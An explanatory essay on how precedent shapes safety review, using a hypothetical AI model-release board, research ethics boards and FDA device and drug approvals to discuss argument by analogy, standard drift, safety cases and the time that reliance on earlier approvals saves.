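# How earlier approvals shape AI safety review: precedent, speed and drifting standards

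## What does it mean for one approval to guide the next?

A safety review body is a group with authority to approve, refuse or set conditions on something that could cause harm. Research ethics boards review studies on people, government regulators review drugs and medical devices, and internal groups at some AI companies decide whether a new model may be released. These bodies usually compare a new case with those they approved before. An earlier decision becomes a precedent when a body uses it as a reason to decide a later, similar case the same way, whether or not a rule requires that. Reasoning from precedent saves work and helps a body treat applicants evenly, but it can also change what the body accepts without anyone choosing the change.

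In a hypothetical case, an AI company's review board gets a request in October to release a model that looks much like one it released in April. The board spent five weeks on the April model and approved it because testers found that it gave novices little help with building a weapon, and because a filter caught most of the remaining dangerous requests. The October model uses the same training recipe and filter, but it scores somewhat higher on the weapons tests and can work on a computer for hours without supervision, which the April model could not. The product team writes that the risk is comparable to April's. The board agrees and approves the release in three days.

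The April model is the board's reference case, meaning the earlier approved study, product, weapon or model with which a body compares a new one. The April decision is the board's precedent. The board may well have been right, and the October model may be safe. But the board has now accepted a higher weapons score and long unsupervised work, and no member proposed relaxing the standard on either. If later applicants can count on the board to accept both, the result is standard drift, a change in what a body accepts in practice without anyone having decided to change the standard.

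### The steps of an argument by analogy

The board got from April to October by an argument by analogy: it inferred that a new case was acceptable because it resembled an accepted one in the respects that matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form. A source S resembles a target T in certain known respects; S has a further feature Q; therefore T also has Q, or something like it. Here S is the April model, T is the October model, and Q is being safe enough to release. The premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it, and nobody has found an acceptable general rule for telling the good arguments of this form from the bad ones. In practice a review body goes through five steps:

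1. Find an earlier case.
2. List the likenesses and differences.
3. Decide which differences matter.
4. Carry the verdict over.
5. Record the result as a new case.

The choice of the earlier case can cause problems because there is usually more than one candidate. In *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gives an example from the 1991 debate over war with Iraq. An American official could have compared Saddam Hussein about equally plausibly to Hitler or to Idi Amin, the brutal dictator of Uganda, with which the United States never went to war. An applicant who picks the reference case has a strong incentive to pick a favorable one. A review body that searches only its approvals will miss any refused application that the new case resembles more closely.

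The list of similarities and differences can include only what someone has looked for. John Maynard Keynes used the term "neutral analogy" for the rest, the facts about the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected the argument because people knew so little about the other properties that might bear on life. The October board has the same problem if no one has tested what the model does in its fourth hour of working alone.

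The hardest step is deciding which differences matter, and counting similarities and differences does not settle it. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same color as", among swans, has the same logical structure as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of the same color gather in groups, but that gives no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so. In *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, Schauer makes a similar complaint about law, that the maxim of treating like cases alike is nearly empty until someone supplies a criterion of likeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives the example that knives resemble guns if the question concerns weapons and teaspoons if it concerns cutlery.

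Which differences matter depends on the reason for the earlier decision. If the board released the April model because it was too weak to help someone build a weapon, the higher test score matters a great deal. If the board relied mainly on the filter, members need to know whether it also covers a model that works alone for hours. If the April minutes give a verdict but no reasons, nobody can tell which differences matter.

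A board that applies an earlier verdict to a new case also repeats any mistake in that verdict. If it finds no relevant difference between the two cases, it can still conclude that it got the earlier one wrong, though a hurried board can easily forget this. A similarity may also justify testing rather than approval. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that meperidine, a compound structurally similar to morphine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He conjectured that it might share morphine's narcotic effects too, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it was an effective painkiller. Schaumann used the analogy as a reason to run those tests, while a board that accepts a similarity in place of testing relies on it much more heavily.

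The October approval then goes into the file. If the entry leaves out the doubts members voiced, the next product team will find a precedent that looks undisputed and can compare its model with October's without mentioning April's.

### Following a decision and learning from it

Two boards could cite the April approval in the same words and mean different things. Schauer, who had earlier written a 1987 article called *Precedent*, explains the difference with a boiled egg. A cook boils an egg for six minutes, likes the result, and boils the next one for six minutes because the cook has learned that this is the right time, not because the first egg got six minutes. Following a precedent, in his sense, means deciding the same way because of the earlier decision's status, even while believing that decision was mistaken.

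His legal example is a 1960 ruling in which New Jersey's highest court refused to enforce a car buyer's signed waiver of the normal warranties because the dealer had so much more bargaining power. A judge in another state can learn from the ruling if they find it persuasive, but a lower-court judge in New Jersey must follow it even if they think it is wrong.

Board members are learning if they reread the April evidence, still find it convincing and check that it holds for the October model, but following if they approve because they approved last time. An outsider may not be able to tell which has happened, because precedent and independent reasons often point to the same result, as Edmundson (2007) observes in *Schauer on Precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court*. He accepts Schauer's test, under which a body has a real norm of precedent only if its members need a better reason to depart from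 an old decision than the belief that it was mistaken.

Edmundson adds that precedent is often most effective where judges have no firm view of their own, since it spares them from forming one. He is defending the claim that precedent matters at the Supreme Court. The same effect is more troubling in a safety review body. Perhaps no member has ever worked out how much help to a weapon-builder is too much, and they can follow April's answer without doing so.

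Justice Louis Brandeis gave one reason to follow a decision even if it seems wrong. He held that in most matters settling a question is more important than deciding it right, because people need to plan. Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, argued that reopening every past decision in every case would increase judges' labor "to the breaking point". Both arguments have some force for safety review, where applicants also need to plan and reviewers also have limited time. But the people exposed to a dangerous product gain little from the predictability of a wrong approval. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on precedent, equality alone gives no reason to repeat a mistake, so fairness to applicants does not justify repeating a wrong approval either. Fairness counts for more when the first review body chose among several defensible answers.

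Old cases are still useful. The law professor Sherwin argues that consulting earlier decisions broadens judges' perspective and helps them assess the consequences of a proposed rule, even if following those decisions is otherwise indefensible. A board can benefit in the same way without letting the old decision settle the new case.

### How firmly a precedent holds

Under binding precedent, a lower court must follow the courts above it, and most appeal courts must ordinarily follow their own past rulings, a practice lawyers call *stare decisis*. Some courts can overrule a decision, which takes away its force. Otherwise, a judge who wants a different result has to distinguish the earlier case by pointing to a fact in the new case that justifies a narrower ruling. The judge's ground for doing so may not imply that the earlier court got its own case wrong. A departure therefore leaves a written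 record that later readers can dispute.

American government agencies have more freedom to depart from a precedent, provided they explain why. The leading example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009). In 2004 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, declared for the first time that a single expletive used for emphasis could count as indecent, and said that earlier interpretations to the contrary were "no longer good law". Fox challenged a later order that applied the new policy, and the Court found the Commission's explanation adequate. According to the official summary of the ruling, an agency must ordinarily show that it knows it is changing position, and it must have good reasons for the new policy. It need not persuade a court that those reasons are better than the old ones, though it may sometimes have to account for its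 earlier factual findings or for people who relied on the old policy.

A committee may have only informal precedent, which consists of what its members remember and perhaps a folder of minutes. No rule requires the October board to follow the April decision, to explain a departure from it, or to ask whether the new case differs from the old one. Informal precedent is therefore easy to abandon in principle, but its influence is hard to see, because members can rely on a past approval without recording that they did.

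### Safety cases and baselines

A review body does not have to rest an approval on likeness. It can ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases emerged in industries such as energy and transport, where assurance had meant following fixed design rules, after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question that approach. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch one for an advanced AI model, and the parts are easiest to see there:

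- **Claim:** the yearly probability that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million. (Buhl and colleagues call the requirement behind such a claim an objective.)
- **Argument:** the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it stays below a set of limits on dangerous capabilities.
- **Evidence:** test results, reports from outside experts who attacked the model, and a record of how specialists chose the limits.
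- **Scope:** a model open to anyone with a free account, with specified monitoring and an allowance for a year of expected improvements. Past that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

They offer this as an illustration and do not say such a case would be good enough. Critics of safety cases in older industries warn of false assurance, because a sound case is hard to write and review. There is little empirical evidence on whether the method works, though most practitioners think it does.

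The statement of scope would have helped the October board, because an April safety case that covered only supervised use would have stopped applying once the model could work alone.

A safety case can still rely on comparison if its central claim is comparative. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe arguments that a system is "no worse than baseline", where the baseline is often an existing human or automated system that nobody formally certified. Such arguments address marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what already exists, but do not establish the total risk. Lee and colleagues also warn that updates to a model can invalidate evidence gathered on an earlier version.

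If the baseline is fixed, the board compares every new model with the same standard, however many models it has approved since setting it. If the baseline moves, each newly approved model becomes the standard for the next, so small permitted differences can add up.

### Drift and deliberate revision

Standards sometimes ought to change, as when a body learns that its old limit was needlessly strict. In a deliberate revision, someone with authority over the standard decides to change it and announces the change, with reasons. The Communications Commission did this in its 2004 order. The commissioners acknowledged that existing precedent would have permitted the broadcast under review, so they imposed no penalty. Because the new policy was public, opponents could challenge it in court.

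The October board has given its critics nothing like that to criticize. Its members can honestly say that they applied the usual standard. In her study of the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a closely related process that she called normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat departures from its own standard as normal.

Whether a change counts as drift doesn't depend on whether it was a good one. A company that openly publishes weaker safety rules has revised its standard rather than let it drift, even if the new rules are reckless. Standards can also drift toward strictness, if reviewers become more cautious from case to case without saying so.

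When a standard is vague, it is hard to tell whether a later decision applies it or changes it. A federal appeals court once accused the Food and Drug Administration, the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, of a "surprise switcheroo" because it thought the agency had rejected manufacturers' applications using criteria that contradicted its own earlier guidance. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out that judgment in 2025. According to the National Law Review, the appeals court had been too eager to read ambiguous, heavily qualified guidance as a definite position. Anyone who claims that a review body's standards have drifted likewise needs evidence of what they used to be, such as a written limit, the reasons given for an old approval, or a list of what the body once refused.

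Where such evidence exists, one can ask whether the board would have released the October model in April, with no earlier model to compare it with. If not, and nobody has announced a change in the standard, drift is the likely explanation. But the same standard could properly lead to a different decision if filters have improved since April or another company has released an equally capable model.

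## How do research ethics boards use their own past decisions?

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee, usually at a university or hospital, that must approve most American research on people before it can begin. Under federal rules, the board must decide whether the researchers have minimized the risks to participants and whether the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. The board must also check the researchers' plans for choosing participants, obtaining their informed consent, monitoring the data and protecting privacy.

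The rules don't define "reasonable," so each board member can interpret it as he or she sees fit, as the law professor Carl Coleman pointed out in *Rationalizing Risk Assessment in Human Subject Research* (2003). Even when the rules define a term, the definition may not help much. They define "minimal risk" by comparison with the risks of daily life or of routine examinations, but they don't specify whose daily life. Coleman cites a survey of 200 board chairs who disagreed widely about whether procedures such as an MRI scan or an allergy skin test exceed minimal risk.

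### Local precedents

The main source on how boards decide in practice is the sociologist Laura Stark's *Behind Closed Doors* (2011). She followed three boards for a year, recorded most of their meetings, and interviewed most of their members and a national sample of chairs. She told a workshop, summarized in the National Academies' *Multisite and Multidisciplinary Studies*, that members compared new applications with ones they had already decided and rarely applied broad rules. Stark calls these earlier cases, and the shorthand rules members draw from them, "local precedents." Members mostly rely on memory for these informal precedents.

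In *The Curious Case of IRB Voting* (2012), Stark explains how board members who often arrived at meetings with serious disagreements almost always left with a unanimous vote. The most jarring dissent she observed, according to Inside Higher Ed, was an abstention. Members supported their opinions with published facts, personal experience ("my father would not understand this form") or professional experience, and the others came to agree with whoever seemed best placed to know. Professional experience tended to be the most persuasive.

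Stark thinks the agreement was genuine, but the written record can hide earlier doubts. A Times Higher Education review of her book described how boards turn individual, subjective assessments into neutral prose that reads as objective judgment.

Stark recounts one deliberation in a 2007 essay. An investigator needed the board to stretch the letter of the rules so that she could recruit the ideal participants for her study. "Let's let her do it," urged a psychologist on the board, citing the discussion the members had just had and his knowledge that she was "very conscientious". The other members could see that the rules allowed a stricter reading, but they were willing to accept the consequences of the looser one. As the discussion closed, the chair said that if something went wrong, the board would have to apologize to the government and "get our hand slapped".

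The board seems to have decided this case on trust in a particular person rather than on any earlier decision. But the approval could easily become a precedent for the next investigator. The psychologist's argument applied to a researcher he knew to be careful. If members remember only that they allowed this way of recruiting, they may allow it again for someone careless.

### Why consistent boards disagree

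A board that follows its own past decisions can be consistent and still disagree with other boards. Suppose two boards receive the same plan to send actors to job interviews without telling the employers. One board's closest past case is a survey of managers, for which it required consent. The other's is a study of how strangers behave in a train station, for which it waived consent. If each board treats the new study like its old one, the first will require consent and the second will waive it.

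Stark presented 18 boards with a hypothetical experiment on whether companies screen former convicts differently by race. Their responses were "very different", Inside Higher Ed reported. She attributes the differences to the cases and problems each board had handled before. She also draws on the experience of Devah Pager, who had to get several boards to approve her actual research on employment discrimination.

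The 18 responses are good evidence that boards vary, but weaker evidence of why. Earlier surveys also found that boards demanded different changes to an identical application, and the usual explanation in those surveys was uneven staffing, time and training. Stark told the National Academies workshop that precedent was a second factor. Intuition may be a third, since many board members in research reviewed by Sarah Murphy in *Ethics Outside the Box* admitted to using a "sniff test" to decide whether a study was ethically sound.

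Stark's observations are more direct evidence that precedent plays a role, because she watched members make their comparisons. However, she observed only three boards. Six others had turned her down, and she concluded from her interviews with chairs that the three she studied were unusually open.

### What the discussion leaves out

A past approval is a more useful precedent if the board actually discussed the hard questions. Charles Lidz, a professor of psychiatry at the University of Massachusetts Medical School, and his colleagues recorded 20 board meetings at 10 academic medical centers, covering 104 applications. According to Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions* (2012), they checked whether each application adequately addressed the criteria in the Common Rule, the main federal regulation on research with people, and, if not, whether the board raised the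 matter at the meeting. The last column below follows from the other two.

| Criterion | Application dealt with it adequately | Board raised it in the remaining cases | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimizing risk | 22 of 104 | 65 of 82 | 17 of 104 |
| Comparing risks with benefits | 13 of 104 | 39 of 91 | 52 of 104 |
| Fair selection of participants | about half | about 40% | about 30% |

Informed consent came up in 98% of reviews, and boards wanted changes to the consent document in 88% of cases, according to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*. But they rarely discussed data monitoring or the protection of vulnerable groups. Among studies that posed more than minimal risk, 21% of reviews did not address ways to reduce that risk.

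Lidz told Relias Media that the discussions he heard were thoughtful and serious, but that they "just sometimes don't cover everything". He thought members often took a study's benefit for granted. Members may have weighed the benefit against the risks while reading the application, but a later reader can't tell whether they did. If the board approved one of those 52 studies and a member later cites it to show that such risks are worth taking, the member is relying on a comparison that nobody made in the application or at the meeting.

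Board members sometimes challenge a comparison. *Topic codes*, a UMass Medical School manual for classifying what board members talk about, includes one member's reply to researchers who had written that their procedure brought "no increase in risk", in effect comparing it with routine care. The member disagreed because patients would be asleep for another 20 minutes and receive extra shocks, and said the researchers needed to disclose the longer anesthesia and intubation and the slightly larger drug dose.

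### Proposals for a written case law

Coleman compared boards to juries. Both deliberate behind closed doors, give few reasons and have no formal way of considering earlier decisions. He thought juries were a poor model for boards, because a jury assigns responsibility for a past event, whereas a board controls what researchers may do next. Judges and government agencies also make rules for future conduct, and he wanted boards to borrow their methods: reasoning by analogy, written opinions and some form of appeal.

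His examples include bad cases as well as good ones. A board reviewing a study that deceives its participants could start with Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people believed they were giving painful electric shocks to a learner. Some suffered severe anxiety when they found out what they had been willing to do. The board could then look at a seemingly harmless deception, such as a study that conceals its interest in how mood affects body image. Comparing the two helps members see which features make deception unacceptable.

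Coleman also wanted boards to share what happened after an approval. In studies at UCLA, researchers took patients with schizophrenia off their medication and gave them placebos. One patient killed himself, and another hitchhiked to Washington to try to assassinate the President. Some boards then began to require that such trials include only hospitalized patients. Those boards knew about the outcomes because they made the news, but a board about to approve a similar study might never hear of a less dramatic injury.

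The federal rules Coleman examined required a board to record its reasons when it refused an application or demanded changes. When it approved one, it had to summarize the discussion only if members had disputed something. He called this "somewhat ironic", since only an approved study can hurt participants. It also means that approvals, which later applicants are most likely to cite, often come with fewer recorded reasons than other decisions.

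He did not want one board's decisions to bind another, because that would give arbitrary priority to whichever board met a problem first. He thought a board should also be free to depart from its own past decisions, provided that it points out the change and explains it, much as American agencies must when they change a policy. He also suggested an appeals panel that could review approvals as well as refusals, for instance when a set number of members had dissented. If Stark is right about how boards vote, dissent would almost never trigger such a review. The alternative he suggested looks more useful: automatic review for certain sensitive kinds of study.

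In his 2015 book *The Ethics Police?*, Robert Klitzman also called for boards to publish their decisions and build up a body of "case law". Murphy explains that Klitzman hoped this would give scattered boards a shared memory and save them from solving the same problem repeatedly. In *Opening Closed Doors* (2018), Holly Fernandez Lynch argues more broadly that openness would make boards more accountable and allow outsiders to study them. In IRB Advisor's *Calls for IRB transparency in a closed door system*, she likens boards to government regulators because they decide whether research can go ahead, even though many belong to private universities or for-profit companies.

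A few institutions have built small archives of past decisions. Sunnybrook Health Sciences Centre in Toronto created a "decision bank", described in *Enhancing Research Ethics Decision-Making*, which sorts its board's decisions by issue and is open only to people inside the institution. The University of Otago in New Zealand has a public archive. One board member quoted in *Consistency is latest buzzword in IRB reviews* kept a file of unusual cases and recommends a spreadsheet. But according to *Managing What You Can't Measure* (2020), boards generally have little access even to their own earlier decisions.

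### The attempt to summarize old decisions

Coleman and Lynch later helped to find out what a usable archive would take. Seykora, Coleman and colleagues (2021), in *Steps toward a System of IRB Precedent*, set four requirements for a summary of a past decision:

- **Comprehensiveness:** it covers what a later board would need to know.
- **Validity:** it represents the decision accurately.
- **Searchability:** a later board can find it.
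- **Efficiency:** people can produce it without too much work.

The team started with decisions on comparative effectiveness research, which compares treatments with one another, and tried several ways of summarizing the decisions. The work proved "more challenging than expected". None of the methods met all four requirements, Lynch told Relias Media in *IRBs strive to improve consistency of study protocol decisions*. The team concluded that boards would need support to write the summaries while they review each study. It planned to test that approach next.

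The thin minutes that Coleman described may be part of the explanation, since it is hard to summarize reasons that nobody wrote down. If so, boards can't easily turn decades of old files into case law, and a useful archive would have to begin with new decisions. The pilot tested whether people could write adequate summaries, but it did not test the main potential benefit, which is that boards with access to them would make better or more consistent decisions.

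### Objections to formal precedent

Confidentiality is a worry because applications can contain trade secrets and unpublished ideas. Supporters of publication suggest removing sensitive details or waiting until a study has ended. Coleman conceded that waiting for published results would not work for very long studies or for rejected applications. Boards could publish only successful applications, but Murphy notes that this could undermine the transparency publication is meant to bring. Maryland has gone further than most places. According to *Opening Closed Doors*, boards there must let anyone who asks inspect their final minutes within 30 days, with confidential material removed.

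Supporters disagree about how much work and money publication would take. Murphy thinks it would add little work, since boards already keep minutes and correspondence. Coleman expected it to need a lot of new money, because someone must write the opinions, index them and search them for each new study, and unpaid members can't reasonably do all that. The difficulties of the 2021 pilot suggest that Coleman was closer to right.

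A more basic objection is that precedent preserves mistakes. The legal scholar Larry Alexander called this the problem of "bad beginnings". Coleman replied that the danger is smaller when past decisions aren't binding, and that comparing cases can reveal an old error.

His reply is only partly convincing. Board members rely on the precedents that Stark observed, even though these have no legal force. Coleman himself expected that once members knew of an earlier decision, anyone who wanted a different result would have to justify it, at least implicitly. He counted this as an advantage because it makes boards more consistent, but it also makes a bad approval as hard to depart from as a good one.

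Old decisions can also go out of date, even if they were right when made. Andrew Hedrick, who analyzes applications for Ohio State University's boards, gave Relias Media the example of survey data without names or addresses. Adding a ZIP code to age, gender and ethnicity may be enough to identify many respondents, though some members regard such data as anonymous. Boards can address this by re-examining old cases before using them as guides. *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers* (2020) recommends that institutions periodically summarize past decisions and check that they were ethically justifiable. The Confidentiality Advisory Group, which deals with the use of medical records in England and Wales, adopted a model of this kind.

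Defenders of local review argue that a board in Boston should not have to follow one in rural Texas, because each knows its own researchers, patients and community. Coleman accepted this for some questions, such as which languages consent forms should use in a city with many immigrants. But he doubted that the risk of a painful rash from a new psoriasis drug depends on the region. Murphy added that decisions vary widely even within one locality, which is hard to explain by community values.

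Stark is more sympathetic to local judgment, and regards a board's decisions as idiosyncratic rather than wrong. The psychologist who vouched for a conscientious colleague used knowledge that a distant board would have lacked. At the National Academies workshop, she proposed ways to keep such judgment while limiting its problems. A single board could review all the studies in a research network, and reviewers could come from the investigator's own field. Institutions could also share archives of past decisions, so that board members would not have to rely on memory.

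### Evidence of drift

No published study appears to have measured whether a board's standard changed over the years. The closest thing is Stark's argument about turnover, made at the same National Academies workshop. Stark argued that boards with long-serving members are likely to develop inertia and look for a narrower set of problems, while those with frequent turnover are likely to treat similar applications differently over time because nobody remembers the earlier ones. Inertia might keep a standard steady, but a narrower search could lower it if members stop looking for some hazards.

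Past decisions may push boards toward leniency. Hedrick told Relias Media that researchers complain, sometimes heatedly, when a board demands changes it did not request for a similar earlier study. They have much less reason to complain when a board approves something it would once have questioned. Coleman suspected that this imbalance skews decisions toward what investigators want. Applicants can also choose which earlier studies to present for comparison. Stark advised researchers in an interview with Inside Higher Ed to cite similar studies in their applications, to show that their methods and participants are not unprecedented.

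Boards can also become stricter, as some did when they added a requirement after the UCLA studies. Many researchers already complain that boards interfere too much. Stark describes a conference audience roaring with approval at a joke that IRBs were committees for preventing research. Either tendency might dominate at a given board, and anecdotes can't show which.

Recent work has not filled the gap. A national survey of board chairs, *Challenges of Conducting Risk-Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials* (2025), found that 77% would welcome a computer program that summarizes the published evidence on a drug's risks and benefits. The same share wanted specific federal guidance, and 67% thought it would help to have an outside group do the analysis and advise them. These answers suggest that many chairs find it difficult to weigh risks against benefits, but they don't show whether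 boards now accept more risk than they used to. Researchers could test this by giving a board a disguised copy of an application it decided ten years ago and comparing the two decisions. If the decisions differed, researchers would still need the reasons for the first one to tell whether the standard had drifted or the board had learned something.

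## How much time does reliance on past approvals save?

The hypothetical AI board spent five weeks reviewing the April model and three days reviewing the October one. It may have asked for fewer tests the second time. Members may also have worked faster because they already understood this kind of model, and the product team may have learned what to put in its application. A better application saves time without any loss to the board, but dropping a test leaves the board knowing less about the new model.

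Figures on the time saved are unusually clear for medical devices, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews some devices by comparing them with an earlier one and others on their own evidence.

### Fewer tests

A manufacturer of a moderate-risk device usually applies for 510(k) clearance and must show that the device is substantially equivalent to a legally marketed one, called the predicate. A high-risk device normally needs premarket approval, for which the FDA assesses whether the device itself is reasonably safe and effective (Institute of Medicine, *The 510(k) Clearance Process*, 2011).

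The evidence for premarket approval can take longer to produce than to review. *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* covered 27 devices that won approval after the FDA gave them priority between 2006 and 2013. The median pivotal trial, the main study of whether a device works, lasted three years. The median FDA review took 15 months, including time the agency spent waiting for the company. The trial for one glucose monitor took three months, while the trial for an ankle replacement took about seven years.

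A manufacturer that cites a predicate instead of running such a trial may therefore get most of its time savings before it applies, which review-time statistics don't include. The typical saving is less than three years, because many 510(k) devices are simple enough that nobody would have wanted a long trial, and the FDA can still demand clinical data if a device's technology differs from its predicate's.

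### Reviewers' hours

The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gives the average staff time for each kind of application, along with the agency's target for its own share of the review.

| Application | Main basis for the decision | Staff hours | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Likeness to a marketed device | 104 | 90 days |
| De Novo request | The device's own evidence, as no predicate exists | 717 | 150 days |
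| Premarket approval | The device's own evidence | 2,077 | 180 days, or 320 with an advisory committee |
| Significant change to an approved high-risk device | The earlier approval, plus evidence on the change | 174 | 180 days |
| Minor change to an approved high-risk device | The earlier approval, plus evidence on the change | 28 | 90 days |

Premarket approval takes about 20 times as many staff hours as 510(k) clearance, but the difference in waiting time is much smaller. For applications submitted in fiscal 2023, the FDA took an average of 127 days to decide on 510(k)s and 302 days to decide on high-risk devices. The 510(k) average rose to 139 days for fiscal 2024, above the agency's goal of 124.

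Deadlines explain part of the mismatch between hours and days. The FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026) reports that high-risk applications from fiscal 2024 that did not go to an advisory committee took 316 days on average, 170 with the agency and 146 with the companies. At least 60% of them spent 175 to 180 days with the agency, whose target was 180. Reviewers evidently tend to use the time they have, so staff hours are a better guide than days to how much work a precedent saves.

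More recent waits look longer. In the first half of 2026, 510(k) clearance took an average of about 156 days and premarket approval about 599, according to calculations by the financial firm BTIG reported in MedTech Dive (2026). The premarket approval average covers only 23 devices, and a few outliers raised it from about 402 days a year earlier. The FDA also cut more than 3,000 jobs in 2025, and the remaining device staff have struggled with heavy workloads. Even so, a separate MedTech Dive (2026) article reported that a draft agreement for 2028 to 2032 would keep the goal for high-risk devices at 285 days and gradually lower the 510(k) goal from 128 days to 112.

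### Easier cases take the faster route

The 20-fold gap in review hours reflects risk as well as precedent, because the FDA sends high-risk devices to premarket approval. It would spend longer reviewing a heart valve than a thermometer even if it never relied on past approvals.

De Novo requests make a fairer comparison with 510(k)s. They cover devices that have no predicate but whose risks the FDA can control without requiring premarket approval. Reviewing one takes about seven times as many hours as reviewing a 510(k). That ratio probably still overstates the time a precedent saves, because a device with no predicate is likely to be more complicated than one that resembles its competitors. Reviewers must also decide how to classify the new device, which they do only once for each type. The De Novo average is also unstable, and rose from 592 hours to 717 in a single year.

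A changed device is much the same product the FDA approved before, and reviewing a significant change takes 174 hours, compared with 2,077 for a full review. Reliance on the earlier approval doesn't account for all of this difference. Reviewers of a change answer a narrower question, and the FDA counts changes that need substantial new clinical data with the full applications, which leaves the easier changes in the faster group.

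Comparisons of expedited and full ethics review have the same weakness. In expedited review, the chair or an experienced member of an ethics board can approve a study without a full meeting. Under American rules, this is mainly for minimal-risk research and minor changes to studies the board has already approved. If expedited studies get through review in half the time, much of the difference may be because they are simpler.

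Readers would have the same problem if an AI company published only the number of days its board spent on each model. They would also need to know how risky each model was, which tests the board skipped and which earlier approval it relied on. A cleaner experiment would give the same application to two groups of reviewers and show only one group the earlier decision.

### Going first with a new device

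The economist Ariel Dora Stern avoided part of the selection problem by studying only devices that went through premarket approval. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), she compared the first device in a new product category with those that followed. The pioneers spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review, which implies roughly 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. Her data covered approvals from 1977 to 2007, according to a conference summary of the paper (Stern, 2014).

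Stern found that approval times were largely unrelated to how new the technology was, which suggests that unfamiliar technology was not the main reason reviewers were slow with pioneers. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* describes one of her examples, the implantable defibrillator, which the FDA first approved in 1983. Starting in 1998, some modified defibrillators received a new product code, and they were still delayed although the agency had been evaluating defibrillators for years. The Washington Diplomat's *Too Slow or Too Sloppy* quotes her conclusion that there was "something more administrative in the delays".

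Unclear requirements seem to have mattered more. Reviewers were unsure how to assess different kinds of study, and companies were unsure what data to collect. Stern looked at nine types of device for which the FDA had published formal guidance on what an application should contain and how reviewers would evaluate it. After the guidance was published, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, according to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. FDAnews gives reductions of 6.6 months for drug-eluting stents, 5.5 for other blood vessel stents, 4.9 for catheter ablation devices and 2.8 for heart valves.

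The guidance result suggests that a review body can gain much of the speed without treating one approval as a reason for the next. Officials may learn from earlier reviews what evidence to require, but publishing a list of that evidence does not imply that a new stent is safe because an old one was. However, the 40% figure may be somewhat too high. If the FDA tends to publish guidance once it has worked out how to handle a type of device, approvals might have become faster even without it.

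Stern (2013) acknowledged in an online discussion of the project that the sample contains only devices that were eventually approved. It therefore can't show whether precedent also speeds up refusals, or how long failed pioneers waited.

Rathi, Johnston and colleagues did not find the same delay in a later study, *Market competition among manufacturers of novel high-risk therapeutic devices*. It covered 40 types of device whose first version won approval between 2001 and 2018 and later faced a competitor. Median review time did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the first, second and third devices of a type. But 45% of the first devices had received expedited review, against about 12% of the later ones, and this may have offset a delay that the first devices would otherwise have faced. With only 40 types, the study could also have missed a moderate difference. Stern's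 result is therefore better evidence about the FDA's first three decades of device regulation than about its current practice.

### Why later drugs waited longer

Drugs show the opposite pattern. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues, 2010) covers 1,080 drugs with new active ingredients that companies submitted between 1950 and 2006 and the FDA later approved. The later a drug entered its market, the longer it tended to wait for approval. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of entry order was associated with 3.6 more months of waiting. On a logarithmic scale, moving from first to second counts as much as moving from fifth to tenth.

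The political scientist Daniel Carpenter had already proposed an explanation. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, models a regulator that watches for harm during a review and must decide when to stop watching and approve. The harm observed by time *t* is

*X*(*t*) = *μt* + *σz*(*t*)

Here *μ* is the drug's true rate of harm, *z*(*t*) is random noise and *σ* sets the size of the noise. The regulator cannot see *μ* directly. Waiting improves its estimate by less and less over time, while patients and the company grow impatient. The regulator approves the drug only when the benefit of approval exceeds both the expected damage to its reputation and the value of waiting for more evidence.

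Patients with no treatment may press hard for the first drug. Once they have one, they have less reason to press for another, so the regulator can take longer. In the model, this can happen even when the later drug is known to be better. The 2010 data fit this account because features of the disease strongly affected the pattern and features of the company did not, which counts against the rival theory that established firms had captured the agency.

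Carpenter's model also predicts faster decisions for companies the regulator knows well, even if their safety record is worse than average. The regulator has less to learn about a familiar company, so it gains less by waiting. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* supports this with an analysis of 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000, in which familiarity was one of two main reasons large firms got faster approvals. A quick decision can therefore mean that reviewers are confident in their opinion of an applicant, favorable or not.

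Precedent probably helps devices more than drugs because devices vary so much. Pacemakers and breast implants need quite different studies, so the first company in a category has to work out with the FDA what would count as good evidence. Drugs are more alike, and the agency has regulated them for longer, so the first drug for a disease can often use a familiar kind of trial, and later companies have less to learn from it. The drugs in the 2010 study also had different active ingredients, so approval of one was weak evidence that the next was safe. The study does not show how much time precedent saves for a generic copy.

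### What the saved time is worth

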